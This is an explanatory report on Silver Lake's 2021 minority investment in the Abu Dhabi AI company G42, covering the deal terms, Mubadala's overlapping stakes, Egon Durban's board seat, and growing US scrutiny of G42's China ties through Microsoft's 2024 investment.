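# Silver Lake's 2021 investment in the Abu Dhabi AI company G42

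## Silver Lake, G42 and Abu Dhabi's state investors before the deal

In April 2021 the American private-equity firm Silver Lake bought a minority stake in Group 42 Holding Ltd (G42), an artificial intelligence and cloud computing company in Abu Dhabi. The companies did not disclose the terms, but newspapers put the price at about $800 million. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, was also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Mubadala Investment Company, which belongs to Abu Dhabi's government, already owned part of G42 and a small part of Silver Lake.

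### Silver Lake and its clients' money

A private-equity firm raises money, mostly from institutions, buys shares in companies, and tries to sell them later at a profit. Each client, known as a limited partner, promises a fixed sum to a fund. The firm, as general partner, picks the investments and calls in the promised money as it finds them. It normally takes an annual fee and a share of the profits.

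Silver Lake closed its sixth flagship fund in January 2021 at about $20 billion, including more than $500 million from the general partner. It described the other investors as pension funds, sovereign wealth funds, insurers, endowments, family offices and individuals, some of them in the Middle East, but did not name them.

Four founders set up Silver Lake in 1999 to invest in established technology companies, at a time when venture capitalists were focused on start-ups. It has bought some companies outright, but it also buys minority stakes, or less than half of a company's shares. A minority stake gives the buyer part of the company's value and any rights it can negotiate, but does not by itself give control. In 2020 alone, Silver Lake invested in Twitter, Airbnb, Expedia, the Swedish payments company Klarna and the Indian telecoms group Jio Platforms, so a large investment for part of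 G42 was consistent with its earlier deals.

In April 2021, Silver Lake (2021) reported more than $79 billion in combined assets under management and committed capital. This total includes money that clients had promised but not yet paid, so it overstates the amount invested. The firm had grown very fast, from $23 billion on the comparable measure in 2016 to a little over $60 billion in September 2020. The reported price of the G42 stake was about 1% of the $79 billion.

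Silver Lake had made an investment with an Abu Dhabi connection before G42. In November 2019 it agreed to buy just over 10% of City Football Group, the parent company of Manchester City, for around $500 million. Fortune (2019) reported that the price valued the group at $4.8 billion, and Reuters' *Factbox* (2019) described the group as Abu Dhabi-controlled.

### G42 in early 2021

G42 was then about three years old. It sold cloud computing, did AI research, and built data-analysis products for industries from oil and gas to aviation. Much of the work it publicised was for public bodies. Abu Dhabi's Department of Health had launched a project to decode the genomes of the emirate's population, which G42 ran on its own supercomputer, Artemis. G42 said Artemis ranked 31st in the world. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the company worked with the same department on mass testing and the vaccine rollout,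 and helped run a late-stage trial of a Chinese vaccine. In October 2020 it set up a joint venture called AIQ with the state oil company ADNOC, which took a 60% stake, while G42 took 40%.

G42 was also buying other companies, including the mapping and geospatial data business Bayanat in January 2020. That September, after the UAE and Israel established relations under the Abraham Accords, G42 became the first UAE-based company to open an office in Israel.

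Nearly all of this comes from G42 or its new investor. The projects are specific enough to check, but the April 2021 announcement claimed "tremendous growth" without any revenue or profit figures to check it against.

Peng Xiao, the founding chief executive, ran G42 and sat on its board. In November 2020, Reuters reported that G42's executives called the company privately owned but declined to name the owners. By the time of the Silver Lake deal, the business news site Zawya could name two shareholders, Sheikh Tahnoon and Mubadala, though it gave no figure for the sheikh's holding.

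Sheikh Tahnoon belongs to Abu Dhabi's ruling family. He is a brother of Mohamed bin Zayed, who was crown prince of Abu Dhabi in 2021 and has since become its ruler and the UAE's president. Sheikh Tahnoon had been national security adviser since February 2016. By 2021 he also chaired:

- ADQ, a state holding company worth about $110 billion
- First Abu Dhabi Bank, the country's largest lender
- International Holding Company, a conglomerate
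- Royal Group, another conglomerate
- G42 itself

He became deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest sovereign fund, only in 2023, two years after the deal.

G42 was legally a private company, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, was responsible for national security, and its customers included the government his family headed. Other board members also had ties to the state. Besides Sheikh Tahnoon and Peng Xiao, the announcement listed Jassem Al Zaabi, chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance, and Khaldoon Al Mubarak, chief executive of Mubadala.

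### How Mubadala came to own part of G42

Mubadala is a sovereign investor, meaning that it invests on behalf of a state. A 2017 law created it as a company wholly owned and supervised by the government of Abu Dhabi, according to the *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment*, a disclosure document from the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds. Its portfolio was worth $232 billion in 2020. Mubadala describes its purpose as earning sustainable financial returns, but its domestic investments are also meant to build up national companies and reshape the UAE's economy.

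Two of the companies Mubadala had built up were Injazat, which sold cloud, cyber-security and other IT services, and Khazna Data Centers, which rented out data-centre capacity wholesale. Mubadala held both through its subsidiary Mamoura Diversified Global Holding, whose *Unaudited Interim Condensed Consolidated Financial Statements* (2021) list Mubadala as its sole owner and the government of Abu Dhabi as its ultimate parent.

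In 2020 Mubadala's board approved a plan to swap Khazna and Injazat for shares in G42. Mubadala's subsidiary first had to own all of Khazna, so on 8 September it added to its 74% by buying the other 26% from the telecoms company du for AED 800 million in cash (about $218 million). On 12 November it agreed to transfer all of Khazna and Injazat to G42 in exchange for a 13.5% stake.

G42 announced the transaction that month and said Mubadala would become a minority shareholder. Neither party disclosed the size of the stake at the time. Mamoura Diversified Global Holding's *Board of Directors' Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2022), which contains the audited accounts for the following year, gives the percentage and estimates the value of the shares at AED 4,298 million, or roughly $1.2 billion. The subsidiary booked a gain of AED 1,726 million on the exchange.

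If 13.5% was worth that much, all of G42, including Khazna and Injazat, was worth about AED 31.8 billion, or $8.7 billion. This figure is extrapolated from one party's estimate and is not a market price. Mubadala's shares may also have carried rights that made them worth more than ordinary ones.

There is some sign of such rights. Mamoura Diversified Global Holding reported having "significant influence" over G42, an accounting term for the power to take part in a company's decisions without controlling them. Accounting rules ordinarily presume that power only when an investor holds at least 20% of the votes. Mamoura had 13.5%, so it had to justify the label, and it cited its shareholder agreement with G42 and "other relevant factors". It did not disclose what the agreement contained. Al Mubarak's seat on the board would be an obvious factor.

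### Mubadala's share of Silver Lake

On 30 September 2020, six weeks before the swap, Mubadala made a separate agreement with Silver Lake. It had two parts that are easy to confuse.

In the first, Mubadala was a client, putting $2 billion into a new investment strategy that Silver Lake would run. The strategy would have 25 years to deploy its capital, while Reuters noted that buyout funds typically have about ten. Silver Lake (2020) said it could invest in young or mature companies in any industry or region, and could make investments outside the mandates of the firm's existing funds.

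In the second part, Mubadala bought a stake in Silver Lake itself from Dyal Capital Partners, a unit of the American asset manager Neuberger Berman that specialises in buying small stakes in investment firms. Dyal had acquired a passive, non-voting interest of less than 10% in Silver Lake in 2016. It sold about half of that to Mubadala, so the money went to Dyal rather than Silver Lake. SWF Institute's *Mubadala Ties Up 25-Year Strategy with Silver Lake Partners* (2020) gives Mubadala's stake as less than 5%. The stake probably carried no votes, since Dyal's had none, but the parties did not disclose the terms.

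How much of the money moved in 2020 is unclear. Mubadala's results for that year report an investment of AED 2.7 billion (about $735 million) in Silver Lake, without a breakdown. That is well short of $2 billion, even if none of it paid for the shares bought from Dyal. The most likely explanation is that Silver Lake had not yet called in the bulk of the commitment, which would be normal for a planned 25-year strategy.

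The two firms had already invested alongside each other in the entertainment group Endeavor, Alphabet's driverless-car company Waymo and Jio Platforms.

### One investor on both sides

Put in order, the holdings look like this:

1. The government of Abu Dhabi owned all of Mubadala.
2. From September 2020 Mubadala owned a small part of Silver Lake, probably under 5%, and was backing one of its strategies with $2 billion.
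3. Under the November 2020 agreement Mubadala's subsidiary took 13.5% of G42.
4. In April 2021 Silver Lake bought its own stake in G42.

Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor, therefore owned part of both Silver Lake and G42 before the deal, though it controlled neither. A share in an investment firm is mainly a claim on the firm's fees and its cut of the profits. The investments themselves belong to the funds, and so mostly to the clients. Any interest in G42 that Mubadala acquired through its Silver Lake shares must have been tiny next to the 13.5% it held directly.

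The overlap probably matters more as a sign of how well the parties knew each other. Al Mubarak had spoken for Mubadala when it announced the Silver Lake partnership, and seven months later, when Silver Lake invested in G42, he was on G42's board. The Financial Times, in a passage that Zawya quoted, described the G42 purchase as strengthening Silver Lake's ties with Abu Dhabi. Neither Silver Lake nor G42 mentioned an introduction by Mubadala when they announced the deal, and shared ownership is not evidence of one.

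No known report or company statement says that Mubadala's $2 billion paid for the G42 stake, and what Silver Lake has published suggests that it did not. Silver Lake has four strategies. It lists the 25-year strategy that Mubadala backed, Silver Lake Long Term Capital, separately from its flagship, Silver Lake Partners; Silver Lake Alpine, which generally makes investments with some protection against loss; and Silver Lake Waterman, which backs companies that have not yet gone public. The G42 entry in the portfolio on Silver Lake's website assigns the investment to "Silver Lake Partners & Alpine".

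Silver Lake's website entry for City Football Group carries the same label, so the label could be a broad category covering two strategies rather than a record of exactly which fund paid. It probably does not include Long Term Capital, the Mubadala-backed strategy, because Silver Lake bought into City Football Group in 2019, before that strategy existed. The companies did not name the paying fund in April 2021, so the website entry for G42 is the best evidence available.

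## The price, the terms and Egon Durban's board seat

G42 and Silver Lake announced the deal in a joint press release on 14 April 2021. They called it a "substantial investment" and described the terms as private. They said the proceeds would help G42 grow in the UAE and abroad, and named Egon Durban, Silver Lake's co-chief executive, as a new G42 director.

The companies' announcement left out the price, the percentage, the class of shares and any rights attached to them. Newspapers called the stake a minority one, which the companies had not done, and the newspapers were almost certainly right. Paying $800 million for half of G42 would have valued the whole company at $1.6 billion, but Mubadala's subsidiary valued its own 13.5% at about $1.2 billion, which implies a total of about $8.9 billion.

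The remark about proceeds suggests that at least some of Silver Lake's money went to G42 itself, probably in exchange for new shares. If Silver Lake had only bought shares from existing owners, they would have received the money instead. If G42 issued new shares, Sheikh Tahnoon and Mubadala would have kept theirs but owned a slightly smaller fraction of a company with more cash. Silver Lake may also have bought some existing shares, which the companies did not rule out.

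The companies were vague about what the money was for, giving no budget or list of countries. G42's offices outside the UAE were in Beijing and Tel Aviv, according to Middle East AI News (2021). In March 2021 G42 had also partnered with the British outsourcing company Serco to encourage government clients in the Middle East to adopt technology, according to Sharma's *Silver Lake invests in Abu Dhabi’s AI and cloud computing company G42*. Either could be part of "international markets".

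### Where the $800 million figure comes from

The price of about $800 million comes from two newspapers, both quoted by Zawya. The Wall Street Journal reported that Silver Lake was investing that amount for a minority stake, and the Financial Times reported that it had paid that amount for a stake. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, as Middle East AI News noted. The Financial Times sentence that Zawya quoted has no attribution, so the paper may have had its own sources or may have followed the Journal. The two reports therefore can't be counted as independent confirmation of the price.

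Other outlets mostly repeated the figure. PE Insights reposted an item from the trade paper Private Equity News that attributes it to "people familiar with the matter", in words so close to the Journal's that it may be the same story. Sharma, writing for The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, credited the Journal. GPCA's *Silver Lake to Invest USD800m in UAE’s AI and Cloud Computing Company*, a one-sentence notice from an industry association, cites Private Equity News but omits both the "about" and the unnamed sources, which makes the figure look like a disclosed price.

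The figure is still plausible. Silver Lake's sixth flagship fund, which had finished raising money three months earlier, planned initial investments of $400 million to $1.25 billion each, according to a memo from the New Jersey Division of Investment. That range is wide, so this is weak evidence for the figure.

American public pension funds are a possible second source because they publish a good deal about the private-equity funds they back. Khan (2024), in *Private Equity Investment*, reported the results of Silver Lake's flagship funds to New Jersey's State Investment Council, but only for each fund as a whole, not for individual investments. By June 2023 the sixth fund had returned 3.5% a year after fees, and its investors' holdings and payouts together were worth 1.1 times what they had paid in.

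Even if the G42 stake belongs to that fund, which is an inference, readers can learn almost nothing about the stake from those results. If the fund had invested all $20 billion, including $800 million in G42, doubling the value of the G42 stake would have added about 0.04 to the multiple before fees, a difference that rounding could easily hide.

*Khazna confirms MGX and Silver Lake as shareholders*, an article in the trade publication MEED four years after the deal, calls Silver Lake "already a minority shareholder in G42" but gives no percentage. If the percentage is public, it is most likely in G42's filings with the company register of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial free zone, or in the prospectuses of G42 subsidiaries that have sold shares to the public.

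### What $800 million could have bought

G42's value cannot be calculated from the price without knowing Silver Lake's percentage stake. The figures below are hypothetical calculations that assume the whole $800 million bought new ordinary shares.

| Stake bought for $800 million | Value of G42 including the new money | Value of G42 before it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $16 billion | $15.2 billion |
| 10% | $8 billion | $7.2 billion |
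| 20% | $4 billion | $3.2 billion |

The Mubadala swap offers a rough way to choose between these rows. The subsidiary's estimate of the value of its 13.5% stake implied that G42 was worth about $8.7 billion. At that valuation, Silver Lake's $800 million would have bought between 8% and 9%. This is the best guess available, but it combines one shareholder's accounting estimate with a price from unnamed sources. The two investors may also have received different kinds of shares, and G42's value could have changed between the deals.

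The same payment could therefore have made Silver Lake a marginal shareholder or one of the larger ones. A 20% stake, unlike a 5% one, would have reached the usual accounting threshold for significant influence. But even 20% would usually be too little to block anything by votes alone. In many legal systems, the most basic changes, such as rewriting a company's constitution, need three-quarters of the votes cast, so a shareholder needs more than a quarter to be sure of stopping them.

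Influence also depends on contracts. A 5% investor with a veto over acquisitions can have more say in a takeover than a 20% investor without one, and the price would not show the difference.

### "Silver Lake Partners & Alpine"

The label on Silver Lake's portfolio page for G42 is the only published clue to the form of the investment. Silver Lake describes Partners, its flagship, as "Large-Scale Technology Investing" and Alpine as "Generally Downside-Protected with Equity Upside".

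Downside protection means that the investor has some claim to its money ahead of ordinary shareholders. Buyouts' *Silver Lake eyes $4bn for sophomore structured equity effort* quotes the firm's description of Alpine from its Form ADV, the disclosure document that investment advisers file with American regulators. The funds can use, among other things:

- preferred stock, which ranks ahead of ordinary shares for payouts
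- convertible securities, which the holder can exchange for shares
- warrants and options, which give the right to buy shares at a set price

Silver Lake told regulators that it expected such investments to carry a lower risk of losing the original sum than ordinary private equity. It planned to hold them for an average of two to five years or more.

Suppose a hypothetical investor pays $800 million for preferred shares that it can convert into 10% of a company's ordinary shares. If the company is sold, the preferred shares entitle the investor to get its $800 million back first. In a $3 billion sale, the investor would take the $800 million, because converting would bring only $300 million. In a $20 billion sale, it would convert and take $2 billion. Converting brings in more than $800 million only if the company sells for more than $8 billion.

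Someone buying shares like these pays for protection as well as for part of the company. If Silver Lake's stake in G42 carried such terms, dividing $800 million by 10% would overstate what the ordinary shares were worth, and the values in the table would be too high.

There is little reason to conclude that it did. The portfolio page does not show whether both strategies paid or how much came from each. Silver Lake's *Khazna Data Centers* shows the same label for the firm's later investment in Khazna. The two strategies also do not correspond neatly to ordinary and protected shares. The New Jersey Division of Investment lists "structured minority investments" among the sixth flagship fund's targets, so the flagship could have negotiated protection without Alpine.

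The sizes of the funds suggest that Alpine did not pay for the stake alone. The $800 million would have been almost a third of the $2.5 billion raised by its first fund, or a fifth of the $4 billion Silver Lake was seeking for Alpine's second. The flagship fund could comfortably have paid the whole sum. If both took part, the flagship probably paid the larger share, but that is a judgement about what was practical, since nobody has published the split.

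Silver Lake does not seem to have sought control of G42. PE Hub reported that the first Alpine fund makes "non-control investments", which fits the newspapers' description of a minority stake.

### Egon Durban

Silver Lake put Egon Durban, one of its two co-chief executives, on G42's board. Durban had worked in investment banking at Morgan Stanley before joining Silver Lake as a founding principal in 1999. He launched its London office and ran it from 2005 to 2010, according to *Egon P. Durban*, a biography from Motorola Solutions, where he was once a director. He also chaired Skype's operating committee. He and Greg Mondre became co-chief executives at the end of 2019. Institutional Investor covered the change in *Silver Lake Preps Expansion With Leadership Shake Up*.

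Durban has since moved up again. His biography on Silver Lake's website lists him as managing partner and chief executive, and Greg Mondre's now lists Mondre as co-chairman, so Durban appears to run the firm alone.

In the 2021 announcement, Durban attributed G42's rise to the "visionary leadership" of its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon, and to a "passionate management team headed by Peng Xiao". He called G42 a "globally respected technology leader" and praised its work with large clients on difficult technical problems. Investors usually talk this way when they announce a deal, so the statement is poor evidence of what Silver Lake had learned about the company or how Durban regarded Tahnoon. Durban did not discuss the price or his plans as a director.

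The documented relationship between Durban and Sheikh Tahnoon is a business one. Durban joined G42's board, which the sheikh chaired. He later commented as a "Board Member of G42" when the company launched a $10 billion technology fund in August 2022, according to Wamda's *G42 launches 10 billion technology growth fund* (2022).

Their organisations have also invested together. In September 2025 MGX, an AI investment company that Abu Dhabi set up in 2024 with Sheikh Tahnoon as chairman, joined Silver Lake in buying 51% of the chipmaker Altera from Intel, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX Joins Silver Lake in Deal for Intel’s Altera* (2025). The repeat business suggests that both sides were satisfied with each other, but it does not establish that the two men are friends or that they negotiated the G42 investment themselves.

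### One seat among at least five

The announcement names five directors, including Durban:

| Director | Main position in April 2021 |
|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Chairman of G42; UAE national security adviser |
| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42 |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's Department of Finance |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Chief executive of Mubadala |
| Egon Durban | Co-chief executive of Silver Lake |

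The companies named five directors, but the board may have had more, since they wrote only that the members besides the chairman "include" Peng Xiao, Al Zaabi and Al Mubarak. Three of the five held senior positions in the state or its investment company, and a fourth ran G42 under one of those three. Durban was the only named director from a foreign investor.

A board seat like Durban's is valuable mainly for the information it provides. Directors normally receive the accounts and the budget, and they discuss large acquisitions, borrowing and senior appointments before the company commits to them. Durban could ask questions that an outside shareholder could not, and he could expect management to answer. But management and the chairman decide what the board sees. Directors might never hear about a routine purchase of equipment or a sensitive government contract, or might receive only a summary.

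Durban could not necessarily share everything he learned as a director with Silver Lake. A director generally owes duties to the company, including confidentiality, even when an investor has nominated him, so Silver Lake would usually need an agreement with G42 about what he could share.

Durban could press for an outside audit, tighter controls or a stock-market listing that would let Silver Lake sell. He would have had some leverage, because G42 had advertised Silver Lake's arrival and a public resignation would have been embarrassing. But if each director had one vote and a majority decided, the other four could outvote him. G42's voting rules might have been different.

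Minority investors know this problem well, and they commonly negotiate protections that do not depend on winning a vote:

- a veto over specified decisions, such as issuing shares, making large acquisitions or dealing with companies connected to another shareholder
- a right to receive accounts and inspect records directly
- a right to buy part of any new share issue, so that the investor's percentage does not shrink
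- a right to sell on the same terms if a larger shareholder sells
- a route out, such as a right to demand a listing or to sell the shares back after some years

It is not known which of these Silver Lake obtained. A veto over dealings with connected companies would have been especially useful at G42, whose chairman also chaired several other large companies.

Silver Lake has a contractual right to nominate directors at Dell Technologies, where Durban is also a director, and has waived seats on two board committees, according to Fintool's *Egon Durban*, a summary of Dell's filings. Dell has to disclose such arrangements because its shares trade publicly.

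Mubadala's subsidiary already had a shareholder agreement with G42, and an investor as experienced as Silver Lake probably asked for protections of its own. The board seat was very likely one of them, since the companies announced it "in connection with" the investment. If Silver Lake held a lasting right to nominate a director, it could replace Durban.

Egon Durban appears to have kept his seat on G42's board. In July 2026, more than five years after the deal and two years after Microsoft invested in G42 and took a seat of its own, Silver Lake still listed G42 among the nine boards on which Durban served.

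## G42's ties to China and the growth of US scrutiny

US officials had objected to G42 by name a year before Silver Lake invested, and their objections became public six months before the deal. Sustained pressure on G42 to drop its Chinese partners began around the end of 2022. The investment is often described as having come before US scrutiny of G42, which is therefore only partly true.

### What was public before April 2021

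The earliest controversy was mainly about Emirati spying rather than China. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that the UAE government was using ToTok, a free messaging and video-calling app, to track its users' conversations and movements. It cited US officials familiar with a classified assessment and its own investigation. People had downloaded the app millions of times, mostly in the UAE, where the government blocks some functions of WhatsApp and Skype.

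Patrick Wardle, a security researcher who analysed ToTok for the newspaper, found that it appeared to be a slightly altered copy of a Chinese app called YeeCall. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had advertised ToTok.

The Independent's version tied ToTok to other Abu Dhabi companies, including the hacking firm DarkMatter, but did not name G42. Reporters also identified G42, however, as the app's sole registered shareholder. The Associated Press reported in October 2020, in *US warned Nevada not to use Chinese COVID tests from UAE*, that one of ToTok's creators was on G42's communications staff and that Peng Xiao had earlier run a DarkMatter product that could search surveillance video to track people. The creator denied that ToTok was a spying tool. The UAE government did too, as Paganini (2019) reported in *UAE government denies using ToTok for mass surveillance*.

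G42 worked openly with Chinese companies. In March 2020 it set up a COVID-19 testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi with BGI Group, a genetic sequencing company based in Shenzhen. The Chinese drug company Sinopharm was its partner in the vaccine trial announced in June 2020, according to Mazzetti and Wong's *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant’s Ties to China* (2023), a New York Times article. In March 2021, a few weeks before the Silver Lake deal, China's foreign minister announced on a visit to the UAE that G42 and Sinopharm would make the vaccine in Abu Dhabi. When Silver Lake announced its investment, it listed G42's COVID-19 testing and the vaccine rollout among the company's achievements, so it almost certainly knew who the partners were.

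US officials had already objected to the testing work. In April 2020 the UAE offered Nevada test kits worth an estimated $20 million, after an approach from Peng Xiao. William Puff, a Homeland Security official at the US embassy in Abu Dhabi, emailed Nevada officials on 20 April to say that the embassy was concerned about patient privacy and about G42's relationship with BGI and the Chinese government. He added that the State Department advised declining testing from G42. Puff also disputed the tests' accuracy, but gave no evidence.

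The same day, the governor's chief of staff urged the hospital that had received the supplies to stop using them. The hospital used 20,000 of G42's swab kits but none of the 250,000 analysis kits. Its spokesman said the analysis kits went unused because of incompatible laboratory technology, not the warning. California also turned down an offer from G42 and BGI, and the embassy declined free tests for its diplomats.

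The US government was inconsistent about this. It did not warn the 75,000 Americans living in the UAE, where the same tests were widely used, and the State Department told the Associated Press that it did not consider the tests a safety threat. US intelligence agencies had not offered public evidence for their fears about genetic data. G42 did not respond to the reporters. BGI said it had not known about G42's donation and had no access to patients' samples or data.

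Mazzetti and Wong reported that US agencies also began looking more closely at G42 and Peng Xiao around 2020, when Washington had agreed to sell F-35 fighter jets to the UAE and wanted to keep the technology from adversaries. This scrutiny was not public, so Silver Lake may not have known about it, but an ordinary background check in early 2021 would have turned up both ToTok and Nevada.

Some people in Washington were already worried about G42 when Silver Lake invested in 2021, and some of their concerns were public. But US officials had not publicly told G42 to choose between the United States and China, and no congressional committee was known to be looking into the company. The United States had also not yet introduced its 2022 restrictions on advanced AI chips, the start of a system that later made US permission vital to G42's plans.

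### G42 under pressure

G42 kept investing in China after Silver Lake invested in it. By March 2023, almost two years after Egon Durban joined G42's board, the company's investment arm, 42XFund, had bought more than $100 million of shares in ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok. Free Malaysia Today's *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023) carried Bloomberg's report of the purchase, which relied on unnamed sources. The fund also invested in a subsidiary of the Chinese retailer JD.com and hired a former JD.com executive to run an office in Shanghai, according to The Wire China.

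In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, raised G42 with Sheikh Tahnoon at the White House. Mazzetti and Wong reported the meeting that November. A dozen people familiar with the discussions told them that the Biden administration wanted G42 to break with its Chinese partners and had raised the possibility of sanctions.

The reporters also described classified warnings from the CIA and other agencies. Huawei had helped build G42's computing infrastructure, and officials feared that American technology could pass through G42 to China. They also feared that the genetic data of millions of people could reach China through G42's work with companies such as BGI. The warnings were mostly about what might happen, and the reporters did not describe a confirmed transfer. They also noted that intelligence agencies find it hard to tell whether a company that does business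 in China has links to the Chinese army or spies.

Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, responded that the company followed US rules and had started talking to Microsoft in late 2022 about replacing its infrastructure. He said it was also moving a supercomputer away from a supplier whose products "included Chinese hardware", in effect acknowledging that G42 had used Chinese equipment. G42 did not answer questions about specific Chinese partners.

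In December Peng Xiao promised to phase out the Chinese hardware. "We cannot work with both sides," he told the Financial Times, as Fortune (2023) reported. By then G42 had reached an understanding with BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that controls chip exports. Under it, G42 would reduce its presence in China or face possible penalties, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in UAE’s G42, Will Get Board Seat* (2024).

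In a letter dated 3 January 2024, Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024), asked the Commerce Department to consider adding G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates to the Entity List. American suppliers generally need a licence to export controlled goods to companies on that list.

Gallagher went well beyond the fears in the November article. He wrote that G42 worked extensively with China's military, intelligence services and state-owned companies, and that Peng Xiao was affiliated with a network of companies that supported Chinese military technology. For the second claim he cited documents his committee had reviewed, but he did not quote them. He named Silver Lake and Mubadala as G42's key investors but did not criticise either or suggest that an American shareholder made G42 safer.

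G42 "categorically" denied that it was connected to the Chinese government and its military industry. In its *Statement on the New York Times article*, the company called partnerships with Chinese companies standard practice in the industry, but said that its strategy in advanced technology since 2022 had been to align with American partners and "not to engage with Chinese companies". The ByteDance purchase is hard to reconcile with this strategy, unless G42 meant only suppliers and research partners. The Commerce Department did not put G42 on the Entity List.

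In February 2024 42XFund said it had "divested from all its investments in China". Two people with knowledge of the sale said it included the ByteDance shares, according to the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US*. Gallagher said he was glad to see G42 reduce its exposure, as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024).

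Five months later, the sale looked less complete. Bloomberg (2024) reported, again citing unnamed people, that the Abu Dhabi investment firm Lunate had taken over management of 42XFund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com. Lunate belonged to Sheikh Tahnoon's International Holding Company. G42 referred questions to the fund, which did not reply, and Lunate declined to comment.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. If the fund had sold all its Chinese stakes in February, Lunate would have had none to manage in July. G42 may have given up the fund while the fund kept its shares. Either way, G42 could truthfully say it no longer held the investments while its chairman still oversaw them. It is unclear whether that satisfied the understanding with BIS, because neither side has published its terms.

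That same July, two House committee chairmen, Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, asked the White House for an intelligence assessment of G42's links to the Chinese Communist Party and China's army. In their letter, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) published, they alleged that G42 and its affiliates still had active ties to Chinese-linked entities, including some working to evade US sanctions. G42's closest published response is the general denial it issued in January.

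A more serious allegation surfaced in 2025. *American National Security for Sale*, a staff report by Senate Banking Democrats critical of President Trump's dealings with the UAE, cites an October 2025 Financial Times article about Biden-era intelligence. US officials had reportedly found that G42 provided American technology that China used to improve its missiles. If this is right, the danger was no longer hypothetical, but the intelligence is secret and the Democrats were making a political case. G42 had issued a general denial of Chinese military connections in January 2024, before the article was published.

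The Trump administration has been more reassuring. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that, after thorough checks and to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties to China.

### Which US reviews could have reached the deal

Silver Lake probably did not need any US agency's approval to invest in G42. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investment in American businesses, and Silver Lake was an American firm investing in a foreign one.

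CFIUS did review G42's own investment in Cerebras, an American maker of AI chips, and cleared it in March 2025, according to the Senate Banking Democrats. In principle, it could also have reviewed Mubadala's 2020 purchase of a small stake in Silver Lake, but a passive stake of less than 10% with no votes or special access would normally fall outside its powers. That review also would not have covered Silver Lake's later investment in G42.

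In 2021, the United States had no general system for screening outbound investment. A November 2020 executive order barred Americans from buying publicly traded securities of certain Chinese military companies, but G42 was neither Chinese nor publicly traded.

The Treasury's outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025, nearly four years after the deal. It requires Americans to report some investments in semiconductors, quantum technology and AI, and prohibits others. The only country of concern under the rule is China, including Hong Kong and Macau. A law passed in December 2025 extends the programme to a few other countries, such as Russia and Iran, but not to the UAE.

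The Treasury's rule could still cover an Emirati company because of its Chinese holdings. Roughly, the company would need a stake or other specified rights in Chinese companies doing the restricted work, and those companies would have to account for more than half of its revenue, profit or spending. G42's known Chinese investments were far too small to suggest that it met this threshold, so the rule probably would not have stopped Silver Lake's investment even if it had existed in 2021.

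Export controls gave Washington more power over G42, but they apply to goods and technology rather than shareholdings. If G42 had been added to the Entity List, Silver Lake could have kept its stake, though the shares might have lost much of their value. Treasury sanctions could have been worse for Silver Lake, because they can bar Americans from any dealings with a company.

### Microsoft's investment in 2024

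On 15 April 2024, almost exactly three years after Silver Lake's announcement, Microsoft (2024) said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42. Both deals gave an American investor a minority stake and a board seat, but the US government's role in them was very different.

| | Silver Lake, April 2021 | Microsoft, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Undisclosed; about $800 million in press reports | $1.5 billion, disclosed |
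| Percentage bought | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| New G42 director | Egon Durban, co-chief executive | Brad Smith, vice chair and president |
| Known conditions on China | None | Removal of Huawei equipment |
| Known US government role | None | Encouraged the deal and advised on its security terms |

Microsoft and G42 signed what they called an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, covering security, export controls and responsible use of AI. Microsoft has since described it as a binding framework "between two private companies", developed in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said US officials had received extensive briefings on the agreement and were comfortable with it. The two governments did not sign a separate accord.

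Microsoft's announcement did not mention China or Huawei. *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, in The New York Times, gave the details and described the deal as "largely orchestrated" by the Biden administration. Under the deal, G42 would stop using Huawei telecoms equipment, ask permission before sharing its technology with other governments or armies, and not use Microsoft's technology for surveillance. Microsoft could audit G42's compliance. The public knows much more about these conditions than about Silver Lake's terms, but mostly through journalists and officials.

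Microsoft could ask more of G42 than Silver Lake could because G42 wanted its cloud services and access to AI chips that American companies could not sell in the UAE without an export licence. If G42 broke its promises, Microsoft could withhold technology and the US government could withhold licences. Silver Lake had already invested its money and, unless its contract provided one, had no comparable way to make G42 change suppliers.

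Concerns in Washington continued after the security agreement. In their letter three months after the announcement, McCaul and Moolenaar wanted much stronger safeguards before Microsoft transferred more sensitive technology in a planned second phase. Bloomberg also reported scepticism at the Pentagon that G42 would separate completely from China.

### Whether Silver Lake drew G42 towards the United States

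The 2021 deal can be read as an early tie to the United States that made G42's later turn easier. G42 gained a well-connected American director, Durban, and a shareholder that stood to lose money if Washington punished the company. Durban was also a director of Dell, which signed agreements with G42. G42 dates its new strategy to 2022, the year after he joined the board.

The people who explained G42's turn away from China did not credit Silver Lake, although the timing is consistent with its influence. Peng Xiao described a commercial choice between two sides. Bloomberg's unnamed sources described an understanding with BIS backed by the threat of penalties, and Smith said the US government had strongly encouraged Microsoft. G42 was also still using some Chinese hardware in 2023, and it bought the ByteDance shares while Durban was on its board, so his presence was not enough to keep the company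 out of China.

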